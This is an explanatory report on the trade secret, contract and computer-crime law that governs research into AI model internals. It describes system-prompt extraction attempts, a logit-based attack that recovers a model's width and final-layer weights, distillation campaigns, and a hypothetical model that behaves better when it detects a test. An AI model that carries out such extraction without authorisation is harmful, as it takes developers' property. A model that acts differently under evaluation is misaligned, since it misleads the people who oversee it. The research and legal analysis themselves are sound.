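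The condition about a duty, read literally, applies only to products in someone's possession, not to products available to the public. But the Directive's introductory notes describe reverse engineering as lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", and add that other laws may limit such agreements. It is also unclear what counts as the product when a customer uses a model remotely, since the public can use the service but never receives the model.

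A valid contractual ban removes the protection of Article 3, but it does not automatically make the research unlawful under the Directive. A court must then decide whether the researcher gained unauthorised access or otherwise acted against honest commercial practices. Member states can protect trade secrets more strongly than the Directive requires, but they cannot abolish Article 3's right to reverse engineer.

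In the United States, lawyers dispute whether breaking the terms of service turns reverse engineering into improper means. The Act's list of improper means includes breach of "a duty to maintain secrecy". A customer who agrees not to reverse engineer a model has not obviously accepted such a duty, because the developer has not entrusted the customer with any secret. A developer can reply that the list is not exhaustive. The developer can also point out that the Act protects reverse engineering alongside "any other lawful means", which suggests that the reverse engineering must be lawful too.

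Gershenson and Pope, who practise at the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, think courts may well find that prompts designed to extract hidden information are improper when they violate a platform's terms. They accept that a court might instead treat such prompting as ordinary reverse engineering, and warn that such a ruling could discourage innovation. Under the text of the Act, researchers have the better argument if they use their own accounts and obtain no secret in confidence. If violating the terms were enough to make prompting improper, any company could cancel the Act's permission to reverse engineer by adding a sentence to its standard terms.

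The first prominent test of this question came in February 2025, when OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical and Pathway's co-founder, Louis Mullie. *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleged that Mullie had tried to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide the model's behavior. One message combined a question about an antibiotic with a request for the instructions. OpenEvidence called the prompt one of its "crown jewels", but conceded that it did not know everything Pathway had obtained.

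The complaint also alleged that Mullie had registered using the credentials of a medical professional in Florida. This was a stronger ground than the prompts alone, because the Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means. OpenEvidence accepted that companies may test competitors' products by examining ordinary answers, and compared this to tasting a rival's soft drink. It compared the extraction attempts to entering the rival's premises under a false identity to get the recipe. Much interpretability research falls between these examples, because researchers often use legitimate accounts to learn things the developer did not intend to reveal.

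The courts never decided whether OpenEvidence's system prompt was a trade secret. Doximity, an online network for doctors that OpenEvidence had sued separately, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew its case against Pathway in October 2025 while keeping the right to sue again. Days later, OpenEvidence added Pathway to the Doximity case and, according to Doximity's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), dropped its trade secret claim. Its claims for computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment survived a motion to dismiss in January 2026. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported on October 20 that the companies had then settled.

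A developer's precautions could matter in the next such case. According to the scholar's post on Written Description, information that simple prompts can easily extract is arguably not protected by reasonable secrecy measures. The post adds that courts give considerable weight to passwords, cybersecurity measures and restrictive terms of use. A ban on reverse engineering can therefore help a developer show that it protected its secret, even if breaking the ban is not itself misappropriation.

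### Exceptions for disclosure

Neither law has a general exception for scientific research. The nearest American provision, section 1833(b) in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Trade Secrets* chapter, gives individuals immunity from trade secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include a secret in a court filing if they file it under seal.

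This American immunity would cover an evaluator who privately tells a state attorney general that a developer lied in a legally required safety report. It would not cover a journal article, a conference talk or a warning to other researchers, so it does not give other scientists a way to check the evidence. It also does not cover reports of dangerous behaviour that breaks no law, and does not excuse unlawful access to the information. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that stronger protection for whistleblowers could counterbalance the secrecy around companies' algorithms.

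Article 5 of the European Union's Directive goes further. Courts must dismiss a trade secret claim when the defendant acted for one of these reasons:

- to exercise the right to freedom of expression and information
- to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, with the aim of protecting the general public interest
- to inform workers' representatives, where the representatives needed the information to do their job
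- to protect a legitimate interest recognised by European or national law

A researcher who publishes evidence that a developer concealed a serious danger could invoke the second exception, even if the developer broke no law. The exception would not cover an article explaining how a model does arithmetic, because that reveals no wrongdoing. Freedom of expression might cover such an article, but the Directive's introductory notes on this right emphasise investigative journalism and do not mention academic research. The exception for legitimate interests could help where another law gives researchers a right of access. Researchers must argue an Article 5 defence case by case, and it does not by itself defeat a separate claim for breach of contract.

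### Four research projects

When a researcher downloads an open-weight model and traces how it answers questions, the developer has no trade secret claim over the weights, because publishing them ended their secrecy. Most of the auditing games described earlier are of this kind. The developer may still keep the training data and methods secret. In the United States, the researcher can try to infer them from the weights, because trade secret law there allows reverse engineering. In Europe, a valid licence term against reverse engineering could weaken the researcher's defence. A licence may also forbid certain uses of the model, but breaking it would mainly raise a contract or copyright question.

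The legal position is less certain for someone who breaches a term against reverse engineering by using a commercial API to infer the width of a closed model's layers. Under *Comet*, a developer suing under the federal Act must prove that others could not readily discover the width by proper means. A cheap and simple method would be good evidence against the developer, who could respond that every customer accepts the same ban, so nobody can use that method properly. The effect of the terms is therefore disputed, and it may decide both whether the width is a secret and whether the researcher misappropriated it.

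Such a researcher can reduce the risk by using a real name and an honest account, since misrepresentation is clearly improper. Automating the work with AI agents may increase the risk, because the post on Written Description describes research suggesting that judges and jurors are more likely to find misappropriation when the defendant used AI to obtain the secret. Even if the trade secret claim fails, the developer can sue for breach of contract, though whether its terms are enforceable is a separate question.

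An evaluator might sign a confidentiality agreement, examine a closed model's activations and find that the model behaves better when it detects a test. Although the evaluator obtained the activations lawfully, the developer can claim that publication discloses a trade secret in breach of a duty. That claim does not require proof of improper means, and the right to reverse engineer is no defence to it. A short description of the behaviour may contain no trade secret, but a paper that includes the architecture and a working probe probably carries more risk.

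The agreement may matter more than trade secret law, because it can cover information that is not a trade secret. A developer could stop or punish publication without meeting the tests in either statute. The evaluator could still report suspected lawbreaking to American officials in confidence, and could invoke Article 5 in Europe if publication exposed misconduct. Such agreements often leave researchers with the deepest access least free to publish, unless they negotiate that freedom before they sign.

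Leaked weights carry the clearest legal risk, but the risk may fall once they have spread widely. If an employee steals a model and sends it privately to a researcher who knows where it came from, the researcher commits misappropriation under both laws by accepting it, even for scientific purposes. If thousands of people have already downloaded the weights, the researcher can argue that they are generally known and no longer secret. That argument is much weaker if the weights were posted only briefly and few people saw them. The person who leaked the weights remains liable even if they are no longer secret.

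A researcher who downloads leaked weights in the honest belief that the developer released them faces less legal risk at first. Continuing to use them after learning the truth is risky, particularly in Europe, where later use can be unlawful even if the download was innocent. In the United States, the ordinary federal criminal offence also requires the thief to know that the theft will injure the owner and benefit someone else, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). A separate offence covers theft for the benefit of a foreign power. Copyright and computer-crime laws may apply even after the weights have lost trade secret protection.

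### No known lawsuit against an interpretability researcher

No developer appears to have sued an interpretability researcher for misappropriating trade secrets. The defendants in the cases above were competitors and people who worked for them. The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that the research is lawful, because few outsiders have obtained the internals of closed models. Most interpretability researchers either study published weights, which are not secret, or work under agreements with the developer.

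Developers also have less to gain from suing a scientist than from suing a rival. Comet based its damages on the development costs that XP had avoided, and an academic who isn't building a competing product has no such costs to avoid. A developer could still seek a court order against publication, or claim large losses if a paper destroyed a valuable secret.

Researchers have no court ruling to rely on, so a university lawyer may advise against a plan to infer a closed model's architecture even if the researcher would probably win a lawsuit over it. Developers rarely need to go to court, because they can suspend an account or refuse access to activations themselves.

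## How much of a model could be copied from what researchers are shown?

Developers withhold model internals mainly because they fear copying, which can take three forms. A thief who obtains the weights can run the model without paying to train it. An imitator can train another model on the original's answers, a technique called distillation. A competitor that learns a design choice, such as a better training method, can use it in its own models. Showing internals to researchers adds a different amount of risk in each case.

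### Counting the dimensions of the logits

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that outsiders could recover some weights through a commercial interface. They exploited the last step of the calculation, in which the unembedding matrix *W* turns the final activations *z* into the list of logits ℓ:

ℓ = *W*·*z*

The number of activations in *z* is the model's width, *h*, which is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA 7B has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so it calculates 32,000 logits from 4,096 activations. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of *W*. All the lists therefore lie in a 4,096-dimensional space, much as points on a flat sheet of paper lie in two dimensions even though the room has three.

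Someone who does not know *h* can find it by counting these dimensions. They send many different prompts and put the resulting lists of logits in a table. The table's rank is the largest number of lists in it that are not combinations of one another. The rank cannot exceed *h*, and with enough varied prompts it normally equals *h*. For LLaMA 7B, the rank would normally rise with each new list until it reached 4,096, after which every new list would be a combination of earlier ones.

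Computers round their numbers, so the match is never exact. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how much the logits varied in each direction and looked for a sudden drop. They tested this on six models with published widths, and for five of them the estimate was within one of the published width. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

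The same logits also reveal *W*, up to an unknown mixing of its columns. In LLaMA 7B, *W* has about 131 million entries (32,000 × 4,096), roughly 2% of the model. That is not enough to run the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

Researchers recovered the final-layer matrices of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They found the width of GPT-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that extracting its full final-layer matrix would cost under $2,000, but did not extract it. OpenAI had approved the work in advance and confirmed the results. The researchers then deleted the data and, at OpenAI's request, kept GPT-3.5-turbo's width secret. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

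OpenAI had given permission, so the study did not test whether a researcher could lawfully do the same without permission. The low price would still have helped such a researcher under the *Comet* ruling, at least until the APIs changed.

### Extraction and defences since 2024

Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* that developers have since removed the queries behind the 2024 attack from major models. They also tested whether a developer could return logits safely by adding noise. Fresh random noise does not work well, because an attacker can repeat each prompt and average the answers. In their tests, about 40 repeats were enough to weaken this defense. Multiplying the logits by random amounts damaged the output and did not hide the model's width.

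Their own defence calculates the noise from the model's final activations and a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so averaging repeated outputs does not remove it. The strongest version of the defence withstood every attack they tried and kept output quality high. However, the noise would spoil exact measurements in research, such as the comparison of log-probabilities that Chlenski and colleagues used.

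Recent theory helps explain why the deeper layers are harder to recover. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy network in which very different weights gave identical outputs. In one of the network's weight tables, 1,792 of the 2,048 entries could change without affecting the output, because no input used them.

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can recover a single attention head of width *d* exactly with *d*² + *d* queries, or about 17 million at LLaMA 7B's width. The attacker must be able to input any numbers and read the exact output, whereas a customer can only send tokens. Transformers also normally use several heads at once. Different weights can then produce the same outputs, so queries alone cannot generally identify the weights.

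These results are evidence against exact recovery of a model's weights, but they are less reassuring about copying in general, because a thief doesn't need the original weights if a different set gives the same answers. Khilar also leaves open whether a similar limit holds for realistic models.

### What activations and gradients would add

Attackers face many of these obstacles because they see only outputs. A researcher who could see both the final activations *z* and the logits ℓ could use ordinary algebra to solve for *W* exactly, without the unknown mixing. LLaMA 7B would require 4,096 independent examples. Each token in a prompt supplies one, so about 41 prompts of 100 tokens would be enough in principle, though rounding errors would raise the number somewhat. The same method works for any weight table whose inputs and outputs are visible. Complete activations from every step inside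 every layer would therefore be nearly equivalent to the weights.

Gradients can reveal weights even more directly. A token's logit is the dot product of *z* and that token's 4,096 entries in *W*, so the gradient of the logit with respect to *z* is exactly those 4,096 entries.

Most interpretability experiments need much less than this. A linear probe, for example, reads the residual stream at a single layer. Even a researcher who sees the residual stream before and after a layer can't get the weights from the same simple equations, because attention and other nonlinear steps lie in between. Someone could still train a substitute for the layer on many before-and-after pairs. The risk depends on which activations a developer shares, how many, and whether researchers can take them away or must analyse them inside something like a secure enclave.

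Published attacks that use internals have so far targeted small networks. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 result in which researchers used gradients to copy a two-layer network almost bit for bit. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues attacked somewhat larger networks using gradients, hidden activations and some of the true weights. Their copies of two image classifiers agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time. Agreement reached 98.9% to 99.9% on the smallest networks, but Biswas and colleagues stress that matching predictions do not prove that the weights match.

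The low scores are weak evidence of how safe it is to share activations. Biswas and colleagues designed their method for an attacker who sees only the network's final label, and used the internals to help with particular steps. An attack built around full activations could score higher.

### Imitation without access to internals

Distillation needs only the answers that any customer can buy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) acknowledges that developers also use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In the same statement, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning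 behind a finished answer, which is more useful for training than the answer alone.

OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives that month, according to Just Security. In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also accused operators linked to Alibaba. In a chapter of *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

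The US government supported the developers. In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They alleged, for example, that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

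The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year, and Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not show how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation.

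Chinese commentators reject the accusations. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state newspaper Global Times that distillation is a widely used technique and that the claims are an attempt to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September, China was warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

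Sources also disagree about how much an imitator gains. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of AI security, cites an earlier experiment in which imitation mostly copied a model's style and rarely its factual accuracy or ability. But the US agencies say that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper. Both could be right, because the recent campaigns collected written reasoning and used Claude to grade answers, and an imitator may learn more from reasoning and grades than from finished answers.

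Logits would make imitation more efficient than tokens alone. A single token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most about 15 bits (log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15), while a full list of LLaMA 7B's logits depends on 4,096 separate numbers. Developers therefore have a reason to limit how many logits they return.

That reason is much weaker for a typical research project. The whole AuditBench comparison took 11,648 agent runs of several exchanges each, while MiniMax alone allegedly made 13 million exchanges. Refusing to show activations to researchers on a project the size of AuditBench would not stop a competitor from buying answers in bulk.

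Defences against distillation can also harm research in other ways. The agencies advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Like distillers, some researchers send large numbers of similar, automated prompts; Carlini and colleagues needed up to 2 million queries to measure the width of ada. If a developer mistook such a project for distillation and altered the answers, the researchers could unknowingly publish false findings about the model. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes, because these were among the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

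### Disclosure of design choices

A competitor that learned a few of the design choices that make models more efficient could save years of work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

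These methods are also hard to contain, because they exist in code, documents and employees' memories, and a short conversation can give one away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways the methods could leak. The experts they consulted considered it highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to states, to spy through human contacts or exploit weaknesses in staffing and procedures.

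Compared with these channels, most interpretability research would reveal little. A list of activations shows a layer's width, but probably not the experiments that led the developer to choose it. Full weights reveal more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can expose some of the methods used to create or improve a model, so a thief who takes them may also learn part of the design.

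### Commercial secrecy and security

When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's technical details in 2023, it cited both competition and safety. These reasons justify different restrictions. Commercial secrecy protects the developer's lead over its rivals. The safety concern is that someone could run a dangerous model without the developer's safeguards and use it, for example, to plan cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

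Leaked weights that have spread too widely to count as a trade secret are still just as useful to an attacker. Other information may be secret but harmless to disclose. OpenAI let Carlini and colleagues publish the widths of ada and babbage because it had already withdrawn those models and considered the disclosure harmless.

A 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues assesses threats to model weights from attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. Irregular, the company of one of the co-authors, summarizes the report in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which counts 38 distinct ways to attack and five levels of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later wrote that a developer might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its design knowledge. By the same logic, a developer could guard its weights closely and still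 be relatively open about research findings.

A confidentiality agreement may be enough to protect a commercial interest, because the developer can sue a researcher who breaks it. It does much less for security, because a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights from an honest researcher's university computer, and no court could recover every copy. This risk is a strong reason not to hand over the weights of a dangerous model, or enough activations to reconstruct them, but a weak reason to stop a researcher from running a probe on the developer's own servers and leaving with the scores.

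Some findings are dangerous even if nobody could use them to copy the model. A researcher with white-box access might, for example, use gradients to find a reliable way to defeat a model's safeguards. Publishing it immediately could help criminals without revealing any trade secret. Carlini and colleagues handled a similar problem by warning the affected companies and publishing only after defences were in place.

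## What do terms of service forbid, and what happens to researchers who break them?

Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's approval for the attack they used to measure the width of its models. A researcher who repeated the attack without approval would probably break OpenAI's contract with its customers. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 forbids reverse engineering and defines it to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". Other developers of closed models have similar clauses, and most also forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The most likely penalty for a researcher is losing the account. A lawsuit for breach of contract is much less likely, and a computer-crime case is even less likely.

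### What the terms forbid

Developers usually spread their rules over several documents. A contract governs the account and binds the user to a separate usage policy, which lists forbidden activities. Chatbot users and API customers accept different contracts, which can matter for research. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, forbid people to extract outputs automatically, so a study that needs thousands of scripted prompts should use the API.

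Anthropic's main rules are in its *Usage Policy* and *Commercial Terms of Service*. Google's API customers accept the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* as well as Google's general terms. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, quotes the additional terms. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has an acceptable use policy (2026) and, for businesses, *Terms of Service* (2026). Meta lets people download its Llama models, so its rules are in a licence.

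| Developer | Reverse engineering and extraction | Training models on outputs | Bypassing safeguards | Publishing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned, unless the law overrides the ban | Banned if the new model competes with OpenAI | Banned | No general ban |
| Anthropic | Banned | Banned without authorization | Banned without authorization | No general ban |
| Google | Banned, including extraction of weights | API terms ban competing models; general terms ban any machine learning model | Banned outside Google's own testing programmes | Banned for outputs of some preview products |
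| Meta (Llama) | No ban in the Llama 3.1 licence | Allowed since Llama 3.1, if a released model has "Llama" in its name | Banned by the Llama 3.2 policy | No general ban |
| SpaceXSI | Banned, unless the law overrides the ban | Banned, unless a business customer's order allows it | Banned without written consent or a place on an official test team | Non-public test features are confidential |

The developers do not explain exactly where ordinary research ends and reverse engineering begins. OpenAI's definition covers attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its systems. Working out the width of a layer fits that description, while counting how often a model flatters its users does not. Many studies fall in between, such as those in which a researcher varies a prompt to infer the model's hidden instructions.

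In May 2024, Google's API terms barred customers from extracting or replicating its models. Its later terms also forbid reverse engineering and extend the ban to any component of the service, including the underlying data. Someone who tries to recover passages of Gemini's training data is therefore at greater risk than before.

The bans on training can affect interpretability research because a probe is a small machine learning model. Google's general terms, read literally, would forbid training a probe on Gemini's transcripts, even though the probe could not replace Gemini. OpenAI is more lenient with business customers, who may use outputs to build classifiers as long as they do not distribute the classifiers. A researcher who posts one online for others to check loses that exemption, although OpenAI would still have to show that the classifier competes with its products.

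Few clauses directly forbid publication, and those that do mostly concern unreleased or experimental products. OpenAI and Anthropic give customers ownership of the outputs, and Anthropic treats those outputs as the customer's confidential information, not its own. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers from showing third parties a preview product's outputs, except those of certain named models. An oddly worded clause in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for individuals requires the company's permission "when using Output" or its brand. The clause refers to brand guidelines, so the company may have logos in mind, but a cautious reader could take it to cover a paper that quotes Grok.

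### Losing the account

The best evidence on enforcement comes from Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Cohere and the image generator Midjourney, and drew on their own and their colleagues' experience testing the models. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research. Midjourney suspended researchers most often. OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, though many researchers were nervous about testing its models.

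The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' identities, but it describes the case of the artist Reid Southen, one of its co-authors, who found that Midjourney could produce images very close to existing works. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. He soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and he had difficulty opening new accounts because the company also blocked his credit cards and email addresses.

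Researchers had few ways to contest such decisions. Longpre and colleagues found that only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Several companies promised not to sue people who reported security flaws, but those promises mostly covered traditional problems such as break-ins to user accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

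Some of this has changed. After seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its promise to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". According to a post by some of the same researchers for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Cohere allowed deliberate stress tests of its API but made no explicit legal promise. Anthropic now promises to make reasonable efforts to notify commercial customers of a suspension in writing and to restore access once they have fixed the problem. SpaceXSI normally gives businesses at least two working days to correct a breach, but can close a consumer's account without notice. Consumers of both SpaceXSI and OpenAI can appeal, but only to the company itself.

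Terms of service now often make an exception for people who have the developer's permission to attack a model's safeguards. Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI all do this, and each company decides whom to permit. An outsider who attacks the safeguards without permission is still in breach, however careful the work. Developers can also act before they have established a breach. Anthropic, for example, may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user it only suspects of one.

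A suspension can disrupt more than one of a research group's experiments. Its members may use the same company's models for unrelated projects, and they cannot repeat or extend earlier measurements on a closed model without access to it.

### A claim for breach of contract

A developer could also sue for breach of contract or, more often, start private arbitration. How much it could recover depends heavily on which agreement the researcher accepted. Anthropic's commercial terms limit each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. If a customer spent only $200 that year, all of it trying to measure Claude's width, Anthropic could claim at most $200 in damages. The limit does not apply if a third party sues Anthropic over the customer's conduct and the customer has to cover the cost.

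OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement gave researchers less protection because its similar limit on liability did not cover willful misconduct, which OpenAI could argue includes a deliberate breach of its rules. According to ConductAtlas, a newer version took effect in January 2026. The consumer terms of OpenAI and SpaceXSI limit only the companies' own liability, and SpaceXSI requires users to compensate it for losses and legal fees arising from any violation.

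Even without a limit, a developer would struggle to prove that an academic test caused it a large loss. The social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had collected posts for its reports on hate speech, and claimed tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. He found that X was trying to punish the group for what it had published, and that advertisers had left because of the reports, not because of how the group had gathered its data. A developer that blamed a critical paper for lost customers would face the same objection.

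A court order to stop the research may be a bigger threat than damages. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep the right to seek such an order in court, while sending most other disputes to arbitration. Arbitrators' decisions are often private and do not normally bind anyone outside the case, so even if a case occurs, other researchers may learn little from it.

### Whether a contract can ban reverse engineering

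In the United States, the leading case favours the developer. Harold Bowers sold an add-on for design software under a licence that forbade reverse engineering. A competitor, Baystate Technologies, bought copies and released a similar product. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003) the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, upheld a jury's finding that Baystate had broken the licence. Copyright law sometimes permits reverse engineering as fair use, but the majority held that people can give up that freedom by contract.

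Judge Timothy Dyk dissented on this point. Buyers could not negotiate the licence, and he objected that any publisher could abolish fair use by printing the same sentence on its packaging. His objection has some support in an earlier case, *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), where another appeals court held that federal copyright law overrode a Louisiana statute allowing such bans. *Bowers* also does not bind the California courts that would hear many disputes with AI developers. Even so, a researcher who relied on the dissent would take a considerable risk.

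By contrast, the EU's 2009 Software Directive voids contract terms that remove certain rights to study computer programs (Article 8). Article 5 lets anyone with the right to use a copy of a program observe, study and test how it works to learn the ideas behind it, while running it in ways they are entitled to. Article 6 separately permits decompilation, turning the program back into something like its source code, but only to make other software compatible with it.

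European and American courts reached opposite results in a long dispute over statistics software. The British company World Programming bought a cheap learning edition of SAS Institute's software and studied its behaviour to write a compatible rival. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that a licence could not take away the right to study a program in this way, and the English courts ruled for World Programming. SAS then won in the United States, where an appeals court in 2017 upheld a finding that World Programming had broken the same licence. The jury's award of about $26 million was raised to $79 million because the company had also broken a state law against deceptive practices.

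The European right may not apply to a model that people use only over a network. The Directive protects someone with the right to use "a copy" of a program, and an API customer does not receive one. The customer could argue that the Directive does not require the copy to be on their own machine, and that they are paying to run the copy on the developer's server. No court appears to have decided this question for AI models.

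It is also unclear whether weights count as a computer program, since they are numbers that a program uses. If they do not, the Directive's ban on restrictive contracts does not protect people who study them. The Court of Justice reached a similar result for databases in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), where a website operator could restrict the use of its data by contract because the law on databases did not protect that data. A developer could therefore be freer to restrict research on a model that has less legal protection.

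Researchers have a stronger case when a model runs on a user's own device. Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* apply the usual ban on extraction to Gemini Nano, which runs on phones. A European phone owner has a copy of the model and can plausibly claim the right to test it while it runs. That right would not clearly cover extracting the weights and analysing their structure, which most interpretability research would require.

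The reasoning in *Bowers* applies easily to a remote service because it rests on the customer's agreement rather than on possession of a copy. AI developers may have a stronger position than Bowers did. Their customers usually accept the terms before using the service, and someone who only sends prompts does not copy the model, so there is less for fair use to protect. A researcher in the United States can more usefully argue about what "reverse engineering" means than about whether a contract may forbid it.

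### Computer-crime law

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding the access one has. Federal prosecutors can enforce it, and companies can sue under it, though they generally have to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. For decades it was unclear whether using a website in breach of its terms was a crime.

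The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but the search broke department rules. The Court held, six to three, that people exceed their authorised access only if they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders. A bad reason for using a part that is open to them is not enough. The Court did not decide whether only a technical barrier can put information off limits or whether a contract can too.

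In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. They asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to rule on the Act before anyone prosecuted them. Judge John Bates held that breaking a public website's terms was not a crime under the Act's access rules, partly because private companies could otherwise decide what counts as a crime. It was a trial court's decision, so other courts do not have to follow it.

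Under this approach, a researcher who sends forbidden prompts from a valid account has a good defence, because the developer has given that customer access to the interface and a model's tendency to refuse a request is not much like a locked folder. The defence is weaker for someone who tricks a model into revealing hidden instructions or another user's data, because the developer can argue that these were off limits. OpenEvidence's computer-fraud claim might have tested this argument, but the companies settled.

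A researcher's legal risk rises sharply after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that Power Ventures violated it by continuing to access Facebook without authorization after Facebook told it to stop and blocked it. Anthropic forbids suspended users from returning through a different account, and a researcher who does so may violate the Act as well as the contract.

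In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers someone who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, takes care to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to improve security or safety. Someone looking for a way to make a model leak other customers' data fits the policy well. Someone who jailbreaks a model to see whether it will write racist jokes may not, because it is debatable whether that is a security flaw. Studies of political bias, false statements or the way a model represents its users generally fall outside the policy. Longpre and colleagues had to widen the department's definition to cover what they call safety research.

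The same policy protects some of this excluded research in another way, by directing prosecutors not to bring most cases that rest only on a breach of terms of service. The department gave the example of fake profiles on hiring websites. But the policy does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue, and the department can withdraw it. It also does not legalise harmful outputs. Longpre and colleagues warn that deliberately generating some kinds of images can itself be a crime, even for a tester.

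AI developers have so far been quicker to accuse people of hacking than to take legal action against them for it. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking its products to obtain evidence. OpenAI made the accusation in its defence, but other people who probe its models could reasonably take it as a warning.

### How much research the terms prevent

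Longpre and colleagues report that, out of caution, some researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting similar work. Some chose tamer subjects, such as attacks that produce text instead of shocking images, or told only close contacts what they had found. Most testing also focused on OpenAI's models, which were powerful and widely used, and on Llama, which people can test on their own machines without risking the loss of an account.

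This evidence shows that a chilling effect exists, but not how large it is. It comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who were campaigning for better protection. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who never started such research, so it could understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it. Llama's popularity also has other explanations, since its weights permit experiments that no API allows. Researchers have also published many attacks on closed models despite the terms, so the deterrent is far from complete.

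Terms of service probably affect interpretability research less than tests of safeguards, because the interfaces of closed models return so few internals to study. The terms mainly deter indirect methods, such as inferring a model's dimensions from its logits. The US Copyright Office came to a related conclusion in 2024, when it attributed AI researchers' difficulties largely to developers' control over their own platforms.

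Developers have serious reasons to keep the clauses broad. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon looks the same whether a scientist or a criminal wrote it, and a company that had to establish the sender's motives before acting would often be too late. The clauses also give the company grounds to close accounts used to copy its models in bulk.

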